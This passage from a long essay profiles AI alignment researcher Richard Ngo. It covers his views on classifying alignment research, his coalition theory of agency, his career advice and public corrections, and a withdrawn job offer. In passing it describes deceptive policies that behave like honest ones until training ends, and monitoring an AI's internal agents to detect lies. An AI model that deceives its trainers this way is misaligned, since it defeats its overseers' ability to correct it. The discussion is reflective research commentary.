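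Ngo also had a research reason for this. He told Filan that many disputes about which alignment research is promising are really disputes about what the problem is. If he's right, a shared reading list could make researchers much less likely to talk past each other, though one person's list could also spread that person's mistakes.

### Which research counts as alignment?

People who worry about AGI often divide technical work into alignment research, which makes AIs safer, and capabilities research, which makes them more powerful. In *Defining alignment research*, Ngo (2024) called this distinction confused because he thought alignment and capabilities were useful terms for describing AIs but not for sorting research by its effects. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which he had worked on at DeepMind, makes language models more obedient and also better at carrying out tasks coherently.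 Methods for catching a model's mistakes will probably also help developers produce better training data. Alignment researchers also disagree about which effects are good, and most machine learning research is too narrow to fit either category.

In *Defining alignment research*, Ngo proposed asking two other questions about a piece of research: whether it is concerned with a model's worst behaviour or its average performance, and whether it tries to understand what is going on inside the model or only how the model behaves. He compared machine learning to psychology in the 1950s, when behaviourists thought only behaviour was a fit subject for science. The comparison follows from the deep learning paper, since a deceptive policy and an honest one behave identically until training ends. His scheme puts scaling up models at the capabilities end and agent foundations, the mathematical study of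 what agents are, at the alignment end.

The scheme is useful for deciding what to work on, but it doesn't remove the problem Ngo started with. He mentioned that MIRI kept its agent foundations research secret because it might advance capabilities, yet he places this work furthest towards alignment. One reader broadly agreed with him but suggested some amendments, including that alignment involves two parties. In this reader's view, people are confused about their own preferences, so researchers need a theory of agents that covers humans as well as AIs.

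### Agency at every scale

Ngo has since been looking for an even broader theory. He thinks the principles of agency are "scale-free", meaning that the same ones apply to the parts of a mind, a whole person and a society. He wrote in 2026 that evidence from economics, sociology and politics could therefore significantly improve technical work on alignment, and vice versa. The idea has roots in *First Principles*, where he argued that a group could have his six abilities even if none of its members was much of an agent.

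His main proposal is that an intelligent agent is a coalition of smaller agents that cooperate. The standard theory instead treats an ideal agent as one that maximises its expected utility, and Ngo thinks it handles cooperation badly. Suppose that two such agents, with utility functions U₁ and U₂, want to merge into a single one. The merged agent would maximise a weighted average:

U = w × U₁ + (1 − w) × U₂

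The two might want their successor to care about being fair to both of them, but the average has no term for fairness, and they can't add one. They could toss a coin to decide whose plan to follow, but the winner would then have priority indefinitely. Ngo later rewrote the passage containing this argument.

A researcher who heard Ngo present these ideas at a conference at Carnegie Mellon wrote a long reply, pointing out that simple chess engines are useful agents with a clear goal and no smaller agents inside them. The organisms in a Portuguese man o' war are so tightly joined that the colony acts like a single animal, and the researcher expected the parts of any highly optimised agent to become similarly integrated. He also thought a coalition would be unstable, because its members might pick a leader at random and become an ordinary maximiser again.

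Ngo replied that the division into smaller agents stops at very simple ones. An agent for picking up a cup, for example, might score 1 if it has the cup within a second, 0 if it doesn't and −10 if it knocks the cup over. A chess program can ignore every rule of thumb because it has calculated so many lines of play, but he thought even significantly superhuman AIs couldn't plan that precisely in the real world. Until they can, an agent does better if one part of it can object that a clever plan looks likely to fail, even when that part can't say what is wrong with the plan. He also replied that the members could all do better by striking a bargain than by picking a leader at random. He didn't address the examples from biology and machine learning because he thought the two sides' intuitions differed too much to settle the matter in writing.

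These replies make the theory more plausible, but they also show how much work remains. Ngo called it an interesting philosophical hypothesis that needs much more mathematics, starting with what kinds of coalition the smaller agents would agree to form. He hopes researchers could eventually monitor the agents inside an AI to detect lies. He admits that this wouldn't be fully reliable, and thinks it makes sense to solve the average case before the worst one. That view is in tension with his advice from 2024. His critic later came to believe that Bayesianism is not a complete theory of intelligence, citing conversations with Ngo as one reason, but still wasn't convinced that coalitions were the right replacement.

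## Is writing in public a good model for other researchers?

Researchers who recommend Ngo's writing usually recommend a particular piece. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher who had been blogging for about two years, published a guide to writing blog posts. One kind of post he recommended was "clarifying beliefs", which means clearly writing down ideas already circulating in a community. He thought this helped newcomers and focused the discussion, and one of his two examples was Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles*.

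That description is fair, but Hobbhahn was praising how the report helps its readers, and he didn't discuss how Ngo works. He advised keeping posts short and putting numbers on uncertain claims, and Ngo's report does neither.

Another admirer wrote on the EA Forum that, if someone asked about people who carefully examine the arguments for existential risk from AI, the answer would be "a pretty resounding 'Ngo'". This writer was disappointed that a chair had rejected Ngo's deep learning paper as "too speculative" although the reviewers liked it. The episode is a point in favour of forums, because people could read and criticise the forum post for well over a year before ICLR accepted a later version.

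None of this shows that anyone took up writing because of Ngo. Hobbhahn recommended blogging from his own experience. Writing posts showed him what he didn't know, and his first readers were kinder than he had feared. He also knew of people who got jobs because of their posts, which made sense to him because some effective altruist organisations give applicants a trial task much like writing a blog post. Guides like his may overstate the benefits of blogging, because people whose blogs led nowhere are less likely to publish one.

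One reader replied that Hobbhahn's guide set the bar too high. Hobbhahn admitted that people could read it that way, though he had meant to lower the bar. He suggested three to five rounds of revision, at least a day apart, and calculated that if a writer spends an hour cutting one minute of reading time, 60 readers together save that hour. He also said that first posts usually get few readers, so by his own calculation a beginner should often stop revising and publish.

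Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks and has supervised more than 20 papers, gives better support for the idea that writing helps thinking. He says he has often properly understood an idea only after writing it up, and that researchers commonly make the mistake of treating writing as an afterthought. But his advice is for people who have already done their experiments. He wants them to get comments on a bullet-point outline before they write any prose, and for that they need a mentor or colleague more than an audience. He also warns that looking for a good story to tell about a project can tempt researchers to ignore results that don't fit. Essayists face the same temptation, and they have no experimental results that could contradict their story.

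### The 2023 career advice

Ngo's own advice to newcomers supports his kind of work less than one might expect. In *AGI safety career advice* (2023), he told aspiring governance researchers to try to become an expert on one topic. He listed about two dozen topics that he thought had no world expert on how they apply to AGI, such as tamper-evident logs on AI chips, on-site inspections of models, and ways of detecting data centres. He advised newcomers to write about their topic as well as read about it, and thought it "very plausible" that someone with no background could, within six months, write a post or paper that advanced the frontier.

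Ngo wanted researchers to do less analysis and to write proposals, which he thought people underrated. A very successful quantitative model might move his confidence in some claim from 25% to 75%, which is a factor of three, but one plan for governing AI could be ten or a hundred times as effective as another. This comparison overlooks that a change in confidence may be what someone needs to choose between the plans.

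Ngo gave junior alignment researchers nearly the opposite advice. He saw many who wanted to do conceptual research, and he told them to assume it was "useless until it cashes out in writing code or proving theorems", and that they would have to do the coding or proofs themselves. He advised them to find the best mentor they could, even outside alignment, and to learn by replicating papers and working with neural networks. He thought a senior researcher with intuitions from hands-on work might be able to think mainly at a high level, but a junior researcher who planned on this would predictably not do useful work.

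Ngo's advice for the two fields overlaps. In both, he wanted people to start with something narrow and concrete, and he told governance newcomers not to begin with broad "strategy research". The fields differ in what counts as finished work. A governance proposal is a document, so writing a good one is a large part of the job, whereas a claim about how neural networks acquire goals needs testing however well someone writes it up.

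Ngo did want technical researchers to do one kind of conceptual thinking, looking for the core intuition for why a line of research should succeed. Mathematics or a complicated algorithm can hide the lack of one. A year earlier, he had told Filan that this was probably the point he most wanted AI safety researchers to agree on. His example was amplification, alignment researcher Paul Christiano's proposal for building a capable system out of many AIs that imitate people. Ngo thought much of its promise came from the idea that imitation can be very powerful without being equally dangerous. A researcher can work out such intuitions in a notebook, and Ngo meant them to guide experiments or proofs, not to be published as findings.

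Ngo didn't follow this advice himself, or at least not in that order. He was blogging about philosophy before he had a research job, and he told Filan that his style was to start "very top down" and then fill in enough detail to make the result credible. But by the time he published *First Principles*, he had a master's in machine learning and about two years of engineering experience at DeepMind. His rule also had an exception for threat modelling, the study of how AGI might lead to catastrophe, which is the work he is best known for. He said the paper he most often recommended on the subject was his own, but he thought most of what people wrote about it was too vague to be useful. So a student who cites Ngo as proof that conceptual essays can make a career is citing someone who has more technical training than many bloggers and works in the one area he exempted.

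His path seems unusual in other ways too. Hardly any company employs a futurist. He also suggested that people who are good at something may eventually feel frustrated that everyone else is missing the point, as he had felt about the case for misalignment, but a few top researchers who read a draft told him they had never felt this way.

Ngo might give different advice now. In the opening post of *What just happened?* (2026), a series on the recent history of alignment, he praised the early writers on LessWrong for taking simple ideas seriously and building on them. He complained that academics expect research to come in paper-sized units, each defended separately, whereas Newton, Adam Smith and Darwin developed their ideas in books and letters. He also called agent foundations the only part of alignment he considered reliably good to promote. In 2023 he had thought it worth pursuing but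 wasn't optimistic about any of the research directions he listed.

These positions overlap, since people in agent foundations do prove theorems. But Ngo had also come to admire work like Steve Omohundro's paper on why AIs with very different goals would pursue the same intermediate ones. Ngo said the paper contained no powerful or surprising results, and it would meet his 2023 standard only because it is threat modelling.

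Some of Ngo's readers doubted that this kind of thinking would produce useful results. One had worked on agent foundations since very early on and loved it, but saw little connection to the AIs that companies are building and called it "only" an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy. Another thought intelligence was probably too complicated for theories like those in physics. Ngo replied that people could have said the same about motion before Newton and life before Darwin. That is true, but they could also have said it about subjects that nobody has simplified since, and Ngo accepted that such subjects exist.

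Another reader brought up the steam engine, which engineers built more than a century before the science of thermodynamics existed. Someone replied that James Watt's engine had depended on Joseph Black's research into heat, but agreed that the science also owed a lot to the engineering. If that history is any guide, theorists do best when they stay close to people who build things, which is roughly what Ngo told junior researchers in 2023.

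### Corrections from readers

Readers made a small correction to Ngo's September 2023 comments on pausing AI development, which he posted in *richard_ngo's Quick takes*, his page for short posts on the EA Forum. He described two futures for the AI safety community. In one, it resembles early hacker culture, and the best young machine learning researchers join because its members understand the models better than anyone else. In the other, it resembles the environmental movement, with a wider reach but fewer of the most competent people, and its members obstruct useful research. He worried that campaigning for a pause would push the community towards the second.

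Ngo didn't say at first that he worked at OpenAI. A reader, Linch, suggested that he highlight this conflict of interest. Linch recalled becoming much more positive about advertising after starting a job at Google, and slowly more cynical about it after leaving. Ngo agreed 53 minutes later, and his post now has a notice at the top. Linch thought such a quick suggestion deserved 10 or 20 points from other users at most, but it got 87, almost as many as the post itself. Another reader defended the score, arguing that some people in the community would have been afraid to raise the matter.

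Linch's correction took almost no effort and was useful to everyone who read the post afterwards, even though Ngo already knew where he worked. If Ngo had only shown a draft to colleagues at OpenAI, they could easily have overlooked the same thing.

Ngo conceded less about the argument itself. Tyler Johnston, another commenter, pointed out that it relied heavily on exaggerated pictures, which anyone could reverse. In a reversed version, the hackers might make progress too slowly or attract more people into building dangerous systems, while the campaigners might win national laws and international cooperation. Ngo agreed that he was appealing to intuition but thought this was reasonable, because people disagreed more about culture than about substance. Nick Laing objected to his treating reluctance to pay for ChatGPT as a bad sign. Ngo compared AI safety people who don't use such tools to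 the Amish, but agreed with Laing that the general public were different. A week after posting, he noted that readers on balance disagreed with him and asked them to explain why. One replied that the dichotomy was false, since people could accept whatever activists were right about and reject the rest.

In another example, a LessWrong reader quoted a passage from *AGI safety career advice* in which Ngo said he had seen compelling critiques of the core intuitions behind Wentworth's work on abstraction. The reader pointed out that both critiques Ngo linked considered the core idea promising. The EA Forum version says only that many newcomers overrate this work, so Ngo seems to have accepted the criticism.

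Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it. Readers who know where a writer works can discount what he says, but they can't see what he decided not to say or what he downvoted. In the second post of *What just happened?*, Ngo wrote about the field's unwillingness to criticise AI companies and mentioned an old post on the subject by Adam Shimi. When Ngo looked it up again, he found that he had strongly downvoted it. He thinks he did this because he was scared of the alignment community alienating OpenAI, and he was horrified at how sycophantic he had been.

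The same series has brought him more substantial corrections than Linch's. In the comments on the first post, Wei Dai, who has written on LessWrong since its early days, objected that Ngo had left out MIRI's plan to build a self-improving AI with its own small team. Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI was still planning this in 2016, and complained that Wei Dai hadn't explained how it affected his argument. But in his next post, Ngo wrote that, as he understood it, MIRI had been trying to build AGI itself, and he referred readers to Wei Dai's comment. Another reader noticed that Ngo praised scientific progress but deplored faster progress in AI, although a real theory of intelligence would probably produce both. Ngo called this "a deep gap that I'll need to bridge somehow". Somebody else responded with a post, *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, which explores strategies that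 might have avoided the mistakes Ngo described.

Ngo discussed so many people in the series that he didn't show it to most of them before posting, though he invited corrections. He still named them because he believes that anyone who tries to change the world significantly implicitly accepts a high level of scrutiny. That standard is reasonable for the head of an AI company. It is less fair to people with little power, who may find a mistaken anecdote about themselves online and know that some readers may never see the correction.

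### A withdrawn job offer

In 2026 Ngo lost a research job offer over things he had said in public. The offer came from Resolution, a new alignment organisation originally called Sequent. *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* describes it as working on several approaches to making superintelligent AI safe.

The account of what happened is Ngo's. He talked informally to Geoffrey Irving, Jesse Hoogland and Daniel Murfet, who all knew him already, and they offered him a job as a staff research scientist working on agent foundations. After signing, he told Hoogland about his politics curriculum and suggested running it again before he started, so that nobody would take it for Resolution's work. By his own description, its topics include the feminisation of academia, racial differences in IQ and anti-white racism, alongside material that isn't right-wing. Hoogland and Murfet then told him they wanted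 to withdraw the offer. Irving later said he was more concerned about Ngo's tweets, because he was keen to hire academics who were new to alignment and worried that they might not join if they heard about the tweets. According to Ngo, Irving said he would have made the same decision about equivalent left-wing posts.

Ngo thought this was wrong in principle, because the leaders of a research organisation have a particular duty to protect free and open inquiry. He also thought it was bad for the research. If the same principles of agency apply to minds and societies, people who avoid contentious questions about society will miss evidence about AI. He said colonialism was probably the best available example of more capable groups disempowering less capable ones. He concluded that Resolution would be a worse place for open-ended thinking than he had hoped, and that he couldn't recommend working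 there. But he credited its leaders for making the offer when they already had some idea he was controversial, and admitted he should have raised the curriculum before accepting.

Many who replied were disappointed in Resolution. One looked up the only Twitter thread Irving had cited, which set out different views of nationhood, and found it polite and quite tame. Others thought the organisation had good reason to worry. One found some of Ngo's attitudes "very distasteful" and said that anyone running an organisation would be right to fear that he would put off staff and supporters. Another distinguished between talking to Ngo and hiring him, arguing that he could do excellent work and treat everyone well but still be a bad hire if other good researchers had sensible reasons to stay away.

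This last argument is the strongest on Resolution's side, but it depends on how many researchers would have stayed away, and Ngo didn't get the impression that anyone in particular had said so. Ngo's own argument also has a gap, because even if politics can teach researchers something about AI, they don't necessarily need to tweet about it, and an employer who objects to the tweets isn't necessarily against inquiry.

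Much of the discussion was about an account that Ngo had reposted, whose other posts several readers considered cruel and racist. Ngo said that, as far as he remembered, he had reposted it only once and hadn't known about its other posts. He agreed that they were distasteful but declined to call them reprehensible, because he thought people now applied liberal norms of that kind selectively, in ways that favoured the left. One reader told him that refusing at such length was hardly neutral inaction, as he had believed. Ngo largely agreed, called his first reply defensive, and said he would have saved everyone a lot of time by looking at the account before answering.

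The episode is better evidence about the risks of political writing than about the risks of the kind Hobbhahn recommends. Ngo doesn't seem to have lost any job because of his essays on deceptive alignment or Bayesianism, and they probably helped him get several. A researcher who keeps to technical subjects runs much less risk, though Ngo would say that this rules out some of the most useful questions. He could bear the loss more easily than most, since he had sold some of his OpenAI equity and was already planning to hire his own research assistants. He acknowledged that decisions like Resolution's are harder on younger, less wealthy researchers.

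He also acknowledged that for a while he had been "doing more lashing out than I currently endorse", and that he should have spoken up more about bad behaviour by the Trump administration. He still thinks it is better to err in that direction than to be too careful, because almost everyone like him makes the opposite mistake. Most of the advice he gets comes down to being more careful, which he thinks people can use to suppress almost any new idea. But he admitted that carelessness over details had led him astray in the past, and said fixing this was one of his main priorities.
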